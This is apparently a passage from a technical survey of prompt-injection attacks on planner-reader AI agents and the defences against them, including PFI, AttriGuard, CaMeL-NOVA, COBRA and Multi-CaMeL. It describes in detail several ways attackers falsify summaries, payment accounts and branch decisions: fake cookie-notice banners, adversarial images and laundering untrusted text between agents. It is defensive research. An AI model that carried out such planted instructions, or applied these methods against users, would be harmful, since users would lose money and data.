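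These success rates do not carry over directly to typed answers, because SWE-agent could read the attacker's full explanation of what to change and why, which a typed schema removes. The location of the code could still get through. For example, a false report might complain about the lines that fixed an old vulnerability, and the reader might pass them on as a suspected "compatibility issue", which is one of the 52 categories. The planner would then examine working security code after being told that it was probably faulty, and might either see that the code was correct or weaken it. Jacob and colleagues did not test this, and their count of extra files would not have detected it.

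### The calendar's free-text description

The list of meeting times offers an attacker little. The simulated calendars have nine one-hour slots a day for seven days, so if the schema uses the same slots, each suggested time has 63 possible values. The other person has a legitimate say in the time anyway, and the planner checks each suggestion against the user's calendar.

None of the type limits apply to the meeting description. The reader writes it as free text, including details such as the location, and the planner inserts it into the calendar event as an opaque variable. An attacker can therefore supply a false address or a link to a fake video call. The planner stays isolated from the text, but the user sees it in their own calendar and has little reason to distrust it.

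The description may also reach the planner later. Jacob and colleagues give the planner read access to the user's calendar so it can find free times. If that access includes event descriptions, the planner will read the text an attacker supplied for one meeting when the user asks for the next. A command that could not pass through the typed fields would reach the planner through the calendar. The case study arranged one meeting for each pair of people, so it could not have revealed this problem. A developer could avoid it by showing the planner only which hours are busy, or by keeping the description marked as untrusted after the agent saves it.

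## False summaries and false arguments in authorised actions

An agent can do exactly what the user asked and still put a false value in a summary for the user, a message sent on the user's behalf, or a payment, as it can with the location in a calendar entry. The list of tool calls looks normal, so only someone who checks the values can detect the fraud.

### Summaries and rankings shown to the user

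A user who asks for a summary of an email usually relies on the summary instead of reading the email. An attacker who wrote part of that email can use the summary to hide a price rise or to supply the phone number of a fake help desk. The harm occurs when the user acts on the summary.

Some of the clearest measurements come from studies of security logs. A web server records every request it receives, so an intruder can put text into the log by sending one. *Poisoning the Watchtower* tested GPT-4o-mini's summaries of such records under four levels of defence, with 120 malicious records in each condition. The table gives the share of summaries that accepted the planted text, left out the attack or played it down.

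| Planted text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marking plus keyword filter | Marking plus fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| False claim to be a security administrator | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Imitation of the log's end, followed by a false verdict | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |

A fourth attack, which disguised its instruction as encoded text, never worked.

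GPT-4o-mini is a fairly good stand-in for a reader because it had no tools in this test and was not part of an agent. The last column is the closest to a reader with a schema, because software forced each summary into a prepared form. The model could still choose a form that made the intrusion sound harmless, and in the worst case it did so 38% of the time. The exact rates are less likely to apply to a real reader, since GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and the logs were synthetic.

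These false summaries would be hard to catch automatically. Without a defence, the imitation attack corrupted 96% of summaries, but almost none of the corrupted summaries explicitly called the event benign. Most left out the intrusion or described it in milder terms. A monitor that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them, although anyone who opened the original record could have seen the attack.

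Success also depends heavily on how the attacker words the planted text. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested eight models on email summaries. Most of its simple attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 in no more than 2% of cases, but the strongest attack succeeded in 68%. The same attack reached 97% against Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. These models also worked on their own, and the benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the model carried out the planted task. The figures therefore show how easily planted text can take over a reader model's summary, but not how often the result would fool a user.

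Researchers can detect a changed summary by comparing it with one made from a clean copy of the source. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) hid text in the HTML of web pages, then compared summaries of the clean and altered pages for shared wording and similar meaning. People also read the results to decide whether each attack had worked. A user has no clean copy, and even with one, a similarity score might barely change if only a single date or price were altered, as in the nearly correct answers that Gong and colleagues tested.

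An agent can sometimes catch a false result by checking the original data. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tests table-analysis agents by running a tool correctly, then altering its result before the agent receives it. The agent might get an outdated summary or a total with a unit-conversion error, in the right format and with no error message. The tables stay intact, so the agent could find the mistake by recalculating the total, whereas an agent that reads a forged email has no original data to check it against.

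Rankings are a kind of summary too, and businesses have a reason to manipulate them. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), an attacking model repeatedly edited a business's own website, checking how an AI recommender responded after each edit. In one run against Claude Sonnet 5, the recommender initially ranked the business second and wrote that it "markets itself as top-rated". A later version of the site had a claim about the business's ranking in the hover text of ordinary links. The recommender then ranked the business first and stated the claimed ranking as fact.

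The first answer was more useful because it showed the user that the praise came from the business itself. The later answer left this out, so the user had no reason to discount the praise. *SIREN* confirmed 62 successful attacks, of which 58 put the target first in a list and four named it as the top recommendation without a numbered ranking. The recommenders were ordinary systems in which one model both read the retrieved pages and wrote the answer. A reader model that ranked several pages in one prompt would face the same claims, and isolating the planner would not help it judge them.

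An online shop is better placed than its customers to notice manipulation. In the threat model of *SCI-Defense* (2026), a seller can rewrite only its own listing and wants the text to read naturally because shoppers will see it too. The shop has all the candidate listings, usually ten, before the model ranks them. It can demote a suspicious listing and tell the seller why, so that the seller can appeal. Shoppers who see only the finished ranking cannot tell which listing influenced it.

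### Summaries sent in the user's name

If the agent emails a summary to someone else, the recipient relies on the user's reputation as well as the text. In Kim and colleagues' phishing example, the user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of a news article, and Alice receives the attacker's link from an address she already trusts. Checking the sender would not help her, because the email does come from the user's account.

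Neither Alice nor the user is likely to notice the fraud. Alice has not seen the article, and the user may never read the message the agent sent. They find out if Alice asks about the message or the user compares it with the article, but by then Alice may have clicked the link.

The recipient can also be another agent, and then a false summary can become a command. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system from three CaMeL agents that used GPT-5.2 as both planner and reader, with policies switched off. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants' details. One agent fetched the records from a database, a second had its reader summarise them, and a third sent the message. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

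The first two agents followed their plans correctly. But the second agent pasted the summary into the sentence instructing the third agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request. The third agent's planner read the planted instruction and added a step to email the attacker. The second agent had made a planned call with a corrupted value, and that value became an instruction injection in the third agent.

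This attack worked in the demonstration but rarely succeeded in wider testing. On MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately. The rate fell to 0.0% when agents sent instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so that the next planner never saw the summary. This separation stops the extra email, but Julie could still receive a false summary through the data channel.

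### Recipients, accounts and amounts

A false argument in a payment can send money directly to the attacker. The payment tool sends the money to the account number it is given, but the user checks the confirmation message, which in the plumber's case shows only the amount and the payee's name. A user expecting a £240 bill would probably notice if it were £2,400. They are much less likely to notice a changed eight-digit account number, and may learn of the fraud only when the real plumber asks for payment.

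Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, using a benchmark called AgentPI. In one of its five attack types, parameter manipulation, the user asks the agent to find a value such as an account number and use it in a tool call, and planted text makes the agent extract the wrong one. They ran the attacks on an ordinary GPT-4o-mini agent with eight defences.

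Two of the strongest defences were Progent, which enforces rules about tool use, and MELON, which runs the agent again with the user's request masked and looks for tool calls that still appear. Both reduced attacks that switched the agent to a different tool to almost zero, but neither did clearly better than having no defence when attacks changed a tool call's parameters. Wang and colleagues explain that these defences check whether an action is allowed, and the attacks that change parameters use allowed actions. A dual-model agent with a fixed plan has the same weakness.

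AgentPI did not include a dual-model agent. The nearest direct evidence is Choi and colleagues' test of forged record boundaries against CaMeL without policies.

Cryptographic signatures do not close this gap either. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates to authorise purchases by AI agents. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes an attack in which a merchant hides an instruction in its product description so that the shopping agent ranks that product first and prepares a mandate for it. The merchant does not need to forge a signature or steal payment details, because the manipulation happens before anyone signs. The user gets a valid receipt for a product that the agent might not otherwise have chosen. The agent was again an ordinary one that read product descriptions directly, but a valid signature would be just as uninformative if a reader had supplied the false ranking.

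A false argument can also bypass the reader. Agents choose tools and fill in their arguments partly from the descriptions that tool developers write. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) presents an attack that finds places in a tool's description where the attacker's chosen value would fit naturally, then uses a language model to rewrite them. The aim is to make an agent choose the attacker's tool over harmless alternatives and call it with, for example, the attacker's account as the recipient. This matters to dual-model agents because the planner normally reads tool descriptions directly and treats them as trusted text. It is not an in-schema attack, however, since no reader extracts the value.

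### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim and colleagues designed Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) to catch untrusted values on their way into important actions. It has a planner and a reader, although its reader may use a few tools that carry little risk, such as web search. In the request to send Alice a news summary, it works as follows:

1. The planner searches the web. PFI stores each untrusted result in a table and gives the planner only an identifier, such as #DATA0.
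2. The planner sends the identifier to the reader with a list of the fields it needs. The reader sees the real article and returns a summary, which PFI stores under a new identifier.
3. The planner calls the email tool with that identifier as the message body. A guardrail finds the identifier and checks whether the reader would be allowed to send email itself. Since it would not, PFI pauses the call and alerts the user.
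4. The alert shows the actual text, where it came from and which argument it would fill. If the user approves, PFI replaces the identifier with the text and sends the email.

The guardrail also raises an alert if the agent's final answer contains an identifier, so it covers summaries shown on screen. When the reader has used several sources, PFI lists all of them, because it cannot tell which one influenced the answer. It raises no alert for data from sources that the user or developer has marked as trusted, which in the tests included every email address at the user's company.

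Kim and colleagues tested PFI with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two benchmarks. In the first, AgentDojo, they changed ten of the 97 user tasks so that the tasks depended on data an attacker could alter, in some cases by replacing ratings with customer reviews. They also added 97 data injection tests, which planted material such as phishing links and false information. In the second, AgentBench OS, an agent manages files through shell commands. It had 19 tasks, 14 of them new, with seven prompt injection tests and 19 data injection tests. The attacker planted data in the names and contents of files in a shared folder.

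Their main measure, the secure utility rate, is the share of tasks that an agent completes without a successful attack. The attacked-task rate is the share of tasks on which an attack succeeds, whether or not the agent finishes the user's task. Secure utility is an average over the four models, and the other rows show the range across them.

| Benchmark and measure | Ordinary agent | PFI |
|---|---|---|
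| AgentDojo: secure utility | 27.84% | 55.67% |
| AgentDojo: tasks attacked through data injection | 34.0–52.6% | 0% |
| AgentBench OS: secure utility | 2.63% | 67.79% |
| AgentBench OS: tasks attacked through data injection | 78.9–89.5% | 0% |

PFI's attacked-task rate for prompt injection was also zero on both benchmarks. The 67.79% figure appears to be a slip, because Kim and colleagues' results for the individual models average 65.79%, but the difference hardly affects the comparison.

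When Kim and colleagues reported zero successful attacks, they were counting an attack as unsuccessful whenever PFI alerted the user, because the user might refuse. The tests therefore show that PFI raised the alerts it was designed to raise, but not that users would have made the right decision. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may not know enough to judge an alert, or may approve it out of convenience.

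The guardrail checks where a value came from but cannot determine whether it is true. If the user had not marked the sender as trusted, the real plumber's invoice and the forged one would produce the same kind of alert, with different account numbers. Kim and colleagues report no false positives, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged operation, even if the data is accurate. With GPT-4o, PFI raised an average of 1.49 alerts per task on AgentDojo and 1.05 on AgentBench OS, compared with 4.11 and 1.84 for an agent that asked before every tool call. A user would still face at least one question in a typical task.

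A comparison with an earlier design, f-secure, helps separate the effect of PFI's guardrails from that of its isolation. Kim and colleagues reproduced f-secure by keeping PFI's identifiers but removing its guardrails and its option to turn untrusted text into instructions. F-secure achieved a secure utility rate of 40.21% on AgentDojo and 10.53% on AgentBench OS, compared with 61.86% and 68.42% for PFI. Part of this difference comes from data injection, which f-secure could not stop, and part from tasks it could not complete because they required the planner to act on untrusted text. The comparison is still evidence that hiding data from the planner does little to prevent false arguments.

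PFI also made the agents less capable. GPT-4o completed 81.44% of the AgentDojo tasks as an ordinary agent and 61.86% with PFI. Among 108 tasks that failed only with PFI, more than half failed because planners used identifiers incorrectly. Newer models may well make that mistake less often.

### AttriGuard

AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, blocks suspicious tool calls without asking the user. It protects an ordinary agent, in which one model reads everything. Before each call, it tests whether the agent would still make the call if the untrusted text contained the same facts but no instructions.

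To do this, AttriGuard runs the model a second time with the same request and action history, but with a rewritten copy of everything the tools returned. An auxiliary model turns code-like structures into plain prose and commands into descriptions, so "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text mentions sending a report. A stricter setting also removes reasons that make an action seem necessary. The original run still uses the full text, because the rewriting can lose details the agent needs.

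AttriGuard then compares the two runs. It blocks a call if the second run does not use the same tool, and allows it if the tool and all the arguments match. If only the arguments differ, a judge model receives the user's request and both versions of the call and decides whether to allow the original call.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on 882 AgentDojo attacks with each of four attack wordings. The attack success rate was 0% for every wording on both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B. Without a defence, the most effective wording succeeded in 33.0% of cases on Gemini and 22.1% on Llama. CaMeL's attack success rate was also 0%, but on Gemini it completed only 38.0% of tasks when there were no attacks, compared with 67.4% for AttriGuard.

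On GPT-4.1-mini, attacks succeeded in 12.17% of cases when AttriGuard only flattened code-like structures, and in none when it also rewrote commands as descriptions.

It is harder to tell how well AttriGuard handles data-flow adversaries. The AttriGuard paper includes them in its threat model, but it reports results by attack wording and does not separate data-flow from control-flow adversaries. It also excludes attacks that change only the text of an answer, so its 0% attack success rate does not cover false summaries shown to the user.

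AttriGuard should catch a hidden instruction in the plumber's invoice, but it misses a forged invoice. Suppose the genuine invoice gives account 20417733, and a hidden line tells the agent to pay 58830146 instead. The original run may follow that line, while the second run, which receives it only as a description, may pay the plumber. The two accounts would then differ, so the judge should block the payment. With the forged invoice, both runs find 58830146 where the account number belongs. The calls match exactly, so AttriGuard allows the payment.

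False text in a message falls between these cases. Two runs rarely produce identical summaries, so the judge will often have to compare them. Its prompt directs it to accept an argument that summarises the original content, but it does not receive that content, so it can more easily notice a changed email address than a false sentence in an email to the right person.

He and colleagues also gave attackers full knowledge of AttriGuard and up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. The attackers succeeded in four cases on Gemini (6.56%) and six on Llama (9.84%). On Gemini, the same attackers broke two other defences, PromptArmor in 29.51% of cases and MELON in 81.97%. Every successful attack on AttriGuard made the agent visit one particular website, using planted text that said only that more information was available there. Because the text contained no command that could be rewritten, the agent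 made the same visit in the second run.

A developer could try the same idea in a dual-model agent by giving the reader both the original text and a rewritten copy, then comparing the extracted values. He and colleagues did not test this. The comparison might reveal hidden instructions aimed at the reader without changing the planner, but it would miss a false account number that appears in both copies.

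## Extracted values that decide what the agent does next

A false account number changes where a payment goes, but the plan makes a payment either way. Other extracted values decide which steps run at all. Suppose a user writes: "If the plumber has finished, pay him the agreed £240. Otherwise, ask him when he'll be done. His last email should say." The planner can't see the email, so it writes a plan for both cases:

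```
email    = find_email("plumber")
finished = ask_reader("Has the plumber finished the job?", email,
                      schema = true or false)
if finished:
    pay(account = saved_account, amount = 240)
else:
    send_email(to = plumber, body = "When will the job be done?")
```

The account number comes from the user's own records and the amount from the request, so the email contributes a single bit, which decides whether £240 leaves the account. A plumber can get paid early by falsely writing that he has finished the job. Foerster and colleagues named this attack Branch Steering. Labels that follow copied values but ignore branches can miss such attacks, as Dongol shows with an example plan. They can also miss secrets that the choice of branch reveals.

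The AgentPI benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes a similar case. A user asks an agent to transfer money only if the account balance exceeds $5,000. The balance field in the bank's data shows $100, but a text description in the same data contains a false claim that the condition is met. An agent that relies on the description makes the transfer, which looks like a faithful response to the request.

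A careful planner can avoid that trap by comparing the balance field with 5,000 in ordinary code, without involving the reader. This works when a source the user trusts supplies the deciding fact as a number or a date. But no such field records whether a plumber has finished, and an agent that operates a computer through its screen has to make dozens of decisions based on what the screen seems to show.

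### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

A computer-use agent operates the mouse and keyboard based on screenshots. It normally takes a new screenshot after every action to decide what to do next, which exposes the planning model to everything on the screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting as CaMeL-NOVA. Its planner writes the whole plan before any model processes a screenshot, and its reader is a model that can interpret images.

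The planner's prompt tells it to build the plan from three kinds of step:

1. Observe. The reader describes the current screen, or software extracts the text and elements of the page.
2. Verify. A model compares that description with a state the planner predicted, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. Act. The interpreter takes the branch that matches the answer. If the branch involves a click, the reader first finds the element and returns its coordinates.

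The planner has to cover every screen the agent might encounter, so its plans are much larger than those for AgentDojo, where tools return structured data.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use, basic prompt | Computer use, observe-verify-act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a reader's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

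Roughly half of the tool calls in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that a given run never reaches, but including them helps the agent complete more tasks. Foerster and colleagues tested plans generated with a basic prompt and with an observe-verify-act prompt on 60 tasks that an ordinary agent, based on the small open model UI-TARS, had already completed. With up to three attempts per task, the agent completed 11 tasks with the basic prompt and 35 with the observe-verify-act prompt. But the extra branches that made the agent usable also gave attackers far more answers to falsify.

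Some web tasks can avoid much of this. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) proposes that, instead of clicking on a website's pages, agents write programs that call trusted interfaces to the site, whose functions have definite meanings. A program that fetches a list of orders directly should not need a routine for closing pop-ups. But few websites offer such interfaces to agents. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes this lack as a main obstacle and presents Baya, a system for tasks whose steps an agent can decide before it starts. According to both papers, web content will still influence the values a program uses.

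### What the attacker knows and controls

Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker can't tamper with the planner but can put content on part of the screen, for example through an advertisement, a forum post or the attacker's own website. They also assume that the attacker knows the user's task and the functions available to the planner, and can roughly predict the plan. They restrict the attacks to web browser tasks.

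The assumption that an attacker can predict the plan is strong. The researchers defend it as a worst case, arguing that a website supports a limited number of tasks, its owner can study how visitors use it, and planners tend to solve similar problems in similar ways. Their measurements support this only in part. When they generated three plans for the same computer-use task, the plans used a similar mix of tools, but almost none of the complete sequences of calls matched. An attacker can therefore expect a plan to deal with cookie notices at some point, but is much less likely to know what the thirtieth step will be.

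The experiments also used no policies, although both CaMeL and FIDES can check them. A policy for an email tool can refer to the recipient, but a click has only coordinates, and the same click might open a preview or submit a payment depending on what is on the screen. Writing suitable policies also takes expertise that most users lack. The experiments therefore measure only what isolation and some checks on the reader's answers achieve together.

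### A fake cookie notice

Many websites show a cookie notice that an agent usually has to close before doing anything else, so the planner's prompt includes a general routine for finding the notice and clicking its button. The attack places a picture of a cookie notice inside an advertising banner. When the plan has the reader find the notice, the reader returns the banner's coordinates, and the agent's click opens a site the attacker chose.

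The attack suits a fixed plan because the agent follows the same routine on every site. Each search for a cookie notice covers whatever is on the screen, without information about which site the agent should be on. Foerster and colleagues used this to build longer versions of the attack. Advertising hosts often check where a banner leads, so one version sends the agent through a harmless site with laxer checks, where another fake notice completes the redirection. Another version takes effect on a page the agent will visit later in the task. These versions need a task that takes the agent through several pages.

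When the agent had no additional checks, the simple version of the attack worked every time the plan's cookie routine closely resembled a sample the researchers provide, but it could fail when the plan handled cookies differently. Some plans searched only for elements that the page identified as buttons, and they found nothing to click because a standard banner, made of an image and a link, cannot contain a real button. Narrowing the search is therefore an easy improvement, though a banner that can contain its own HTML can include a real button.

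### An altered image

The other attack also uses a banner, but the agent never clicks on it. The attacker changes the banner's pixels so that the reader gives a wrong answer about a different part of the page. To a person, the banner looks like visual noise.

In the demonstration, the user wanted to browse a natural products database on a medical website. When the banner at the top of the page was altered, the reader returned the coordinates of a link to one drug, along with an explanation that the drug was a natural product, which made the choice sound reasonable. A company could use this method to direct agents to its product pages.

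This attack needs much more access than the fake notice. Foerster and colleagues used the public weights of UI-TARS to calculate the pixel changes, adjusting them over 2,000 rounds on a known screenshot. They added random noise to make the result more robust, but they report one worked example and no success rate across pages. The example shows that the attack is possible against a reader with public weights, but gives little indication of how often it would work on a live website.

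### Checking the reader's answers

Foerster and colleagues tried two defences based on redundancy, an idea from fault-tolerant computing in which a system computes a result in more than one way and treats disagreement as a fault. In the page-structure check, a separate model (Claude Haiku 4.5) compares the reader's answer with the page's underlying structure, the list of elements from which the browser draws the page. The stronger defence adds another model (GPT-5), which judges whether the answer matches both the screenshot and the original instruction. If either model finds a problem, the agent stops.

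The page-structure check can catch a fake notice in a standard banner because the page labels the area as an advertisement. It doesn't work on a banner with its own HTML, because the attacker's cookie notice replaces that label. The model that examines the screenshot has to judge by appearance, and it had trouble telling the fake notice from a real one.

| | Page-structure check | Structure check plus second model |
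|---|---|---|
| Type of banner used in the attack | Standard | Own HTML |
| Attacks flagged | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms: browser tasks | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| False alarms: other tasks | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| False alarms: all tasks | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |

The samples are tiny, so five detections in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%. The false-alarm figures accumulate over up to five attempts at each task, so they overstate the chance of an alarm on a single attempt. On the first attempt at the eight browser tasks, the page-structure check raised no false alarms and the stronger defence raised two. Even so, neither defence is close to adequate, because each missed about half of the attacks that its designers had told it to look for.

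All the false alarms on browser tasks came from genuine cookie notices that a checker misclassified as fake. A stricter setting is unlikely to help much, because fake and genuine notices differ mainly in who put them there, which is hard to judge from their appearance. The one false alarm outside the browser came from a spreadsheet cell that the structure checker misclassified as a malicious overlay.

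The altered image got past the stronger defence even when Foerster and colleagues configured it to favour security, which caused many false alarms. They had expected using different models to give some protection, because an image designed to fool one model often fails to fool another. But the second model can only reject answers that look wrong, so the image does not have to fool that model's vision as well. It only has to make the reader give a plausible answer, in this case a real link with a sensible reason for clicking it.

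The redundancy in the stronger defence also raised CaMeL-NOVA's total token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent. The cost of running 17 tasks, with up to five attempts each, rose from $5.40 to $18.37.

### What the separation still prevents

Foerster and colleagues argue that isolation is still valuable because even the best fake notice cannot make the agent run an action that the planner never wrote. Users can also inspect and approve a written plan before it runs, and other defences can build on its fixed structure.

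They further argue that the remaining attacks become harder as the damage increases. Their list of attacker goals amounts to the following:

| Attacker's goal | What the plan must include | What the attacker must falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Open another website | A search for something predictable, such as a cookie notice | One answer |
| Make the task fail | A search that can lead to a dead end | One answer |
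| Click an element of the attacker's choice | A search for an element on the page | One answer, usually with an altered image |
| Transfer money or submit a form | A step that transfers or submits | At least two answers that agree with each other |
| Steal data | A step that reads data and a later step that sends it | The answers used in both steps |
| Run an action missing from the plan | Not applicable | Impossible |

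To redirect a transfer, for instance, the attacker may have to falsify the positions of both the recipient field and the confirmation button. The agent must also be logged in to the bank at that moment, which the attacker cannot observe. Stealing money requires anticipating the details of a specific task, while redirecting a browser only requires anticipating a common routine.

This is a good argument about clicking, but it doesn't apply to agents with well-defined tools. An attacker needs only one false bit to trigger the plumber's payment, because the plan has already put the recipient, the amount and the confirmation into a single call. Even for agents that click, the need for two consistent answers may be less of an obstacle than it seems. If a fake notice first takes the agent to a page that the attacker controls, the attacker writes everything the reader sees from then on and can easily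 make several answers agree. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated the redirection but not a theft that starts from it.

### STEER-Bench

A follow-up paper by some of the same researchers suggests that serious damage is easier to cause than the list implies. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEER-Bench, a benchmark of 101 tasks in nine areas, including bank transfers, warehouse orders and changes to medication doses. The researchers could run 74 of its attack configurations on existing agents. The harmful outcome occurred in 65 of these (87.8%) with CaMeL-NOVA, which isolates its planner, and in 67 (90.5%) with an ordinary agent that planned as it went, so isolating the planner made almost no difference.

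The benchmark behind those figures uses "branch steering" more broadly than the plumber example does. One group of attacks changes a field, such as an amount, while the agent still performs the right action at the right destination. In this report's terms, that is an in-schema attack on a tool argument, and it succeeded against CaMeL-NOVA in 96% of the applicable cases. Another group tests whether permissions expire when the agent moves from one branch to another, and those attacks succeeded in 40%.

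In nine cases, the planted content was meant to add an action outside the plan. CaMeL-NOVA should have made that impossible, yet the harmful outcome occurred in 89% of these cases. STEER-Bench measures attack success by what happened in the simulated application, and the agent probably performed a click that was in the plan but had an effect the planner never intended. If so, CaMeL-NOVA kept the agent to the planned clicks, but this did not protect the user.

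Zingrillo and colleagues then built a defence, COBRA, that limits what each branch may do. It works as follows:

1. The planner writes a branching plan from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
2. Before the agent sees any untrusted content, the planner attaches limits to each branch, such as which sites it may contact, which operations it may perform there and which values a field may hold.
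3. The interpreter runs the plan, with the reader supplying observations, and activates the limits for whichever branch it takes.
4. Software outside the models inspects each outgoing web request or tool call and blocks any that breaks those limits.

The same click can have different effects, so the software cannot tell from its coordinates whether it will pay somebody. The software can instead check the web request that the click produces, which specifies the operation and usually the amount.

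COBRA blocked all 199 attack cases in STEER-Bench. When the researchers switched off the protection that each case was designed to test, 174 succeeded, so those protections had been stopping most of the attacks. In 138 runs without an attack, COBRA blocked a legitimate action four times. The same team designed the benchmark and the defence, so these results are weaker evidence than results on someone else's tests would be, but COBRA also did well on four published benchmarks. On one of them, WASP, all 14 attacks that misused an operation on a permitted site succeeded when COBRA had only a list of permitted sites, and none succeeded when it had approved descriptions of the sites' operations. COBRA could not stop two other WASP attacks because they changed only the meaning of text that the agent was allowed to post.

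The limits also depend on how well the planner writes them. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote the correct limits for 30 cases by hand and compared them with COBRA's. COBRA's were right in 28 cases, too strict in one and too loose in one.

COBRA does not check that the condition for taking a branch is true. If the plumber falsely reports that he has finished, a £240 payment to his saved account satisfies every limit on that branch. To avoid such branches, COBRA's planner should ask the user before finalizing the plan whenever the user's permission for an action depends on a fact that only untrusted content could establish. Here it would ask whether the plumber has finished, which protects the payment but requires the user to do part of the task.

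The evidence that COBRA asks at the right times comes mostly from requests that left out a value, such as a delivery address. The planner asked before acting in 20 of 22 such cases. In later runs, a simulated user answered by either supplying the value or telling the agent to use the record on file. Without an attack, the agent finished 10 of 11 tasks when it got the value and none of 11 when told to use the record. It stopped safely each time, but this would frustrate a user who had just given permission. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that these runs do not show that the agent handles factual conditions reliably in general.

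COBRA's effect on ordinary usefulness depends on the models, and a capable model loses more from having to plan without seeing the screen. With GPT-5 as planner and UI-TARS as reader, COBRA completed 36.8% of 361 computer tasks, compared with 23.5% for UI-TARS working in the usual way. With the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles, it completed 38.8%, compared with 51.0% for that model working in the usual way.

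### When a document chooses the tools

A branch lets the attacker choose among alternatives that the planner prepared for the task. A plan can also include every alternative at once. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. An isolated planner should fail at this task because it cannot know what the file contains.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL sometimes gets around the problem. Running it without policies, they saw the planner write what they describe as an "interpreter loop", which goes through the file's instructions and has a case for each available tool. A simplified version might look like this:

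```
file  = read_file("instructions.txt")
steps = ask_reader("List the instructions in this file", file,
                   schema = list of {tool: one of the bank's tools,
                                     details: text})
for step in steps:
    if step.tool == "send_money":        send_money(step.details)
    elif step.tool == "update_password": update_password(step.details)
    elif ...                             # and so on for every tool
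```

The planner wrote this program before the agent opened the file, so the file's contents can't change the code. But they determine which tools run, how many times, in what order and with what arguments. Whoever writes the file therefore has almost as much control as an attacker who has taken over an ordinary agent.

Garby and colleagues noticed this because two attacks succeeded, one with GPT-5.2 and one with MiMo-v2.5. They had sorted the benchmark's pairs of tasks and attacks into two groups, and both successes were in the group where the attack needed a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task should never contain. Isolation ought to stop those attacks without any policy. Two successes among 340 completed runs is a low rate, but they happened because the planner sensibly tried to do what the user asked, so better planners may well produce such loops more often.

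This case is also hard to classify. A request to follow a document's instructions normally falls outside the definition of an in-schema attack because the document changes the plan. Here the plan stays the same and the reader's answer fits the schema, so a planted instruction technically counts as an in-schema attack, but it has the effect of an instruction injection. The distinction between the two depends on the plan limiting untrusted text to a small set of choices, and this plan sets no such limit.

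A developer can make the loop much less dangerous by including only the tools that the request implies, such as a single payment to a saved contact. Anyone who reads the plan before it runs can also see that it lets text in the file trigger the password tool. Neither precaution helps a user who wants the agent to do whatever the file says, because that request gives control to the file's author.

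Agents that plan one step at a time face a similar problem. When Foerster and colleagues adapted FIDES to computer use, its planner had to see some yes-or-no answers to choose the next step. A planner that keeps asking about the same hidden text could eventually reconstruct it, including any instructions it contains. Foerster and colleagues therefore limited each run to 15 screen actions and 70 function calls of any kind, and let the planner use each variable at most five times. These limits reduce how much text can get through, but the researchers do not prove that the remainder is harmless.

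### When one agent's value becomes another's prompt

When a system has several agents, untrusted text can reach a planner without a loop. In one case, an agent pasted a summary of job applicants into its request to another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

They also argue that this is a general weakness of such systems. Their argument assumes that agents are arranged in a tree, where a parent calls a child the same way it calls a tool, and that users can ask for anything the tools support, including tasks that pass the result of one call into the next. If any tool returns untrusted data, some user request will lead one agent to fetch that data and put it in a request to another agent, whose plan then depends on untrusted text. The whole system can therefore lose the guarantee that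 each agent has individually. The argument establishes only that such a request exists, not how common such requests are.

Their solution, Multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a message in ordinary language, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of opaque variables. To send feedback on a website, for example, a parent agent writes a message such as "Send a direct message to the recipient with the provided content" and puts the feedback itself in a variable.

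The parent's planner might ignore this convention, so the interpreter enforces it by tracking where each value came from and refusing any call whose message depends on a tool's output. Variables keep their provenance labels, so a policy could check a value that has passed through several agents, but Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without policies.

They tested the design on MultiAgentDojo, which divides AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialist agents and adds a coordinator. The table shows the attack success rate for each model and design over 949 attacks.

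| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

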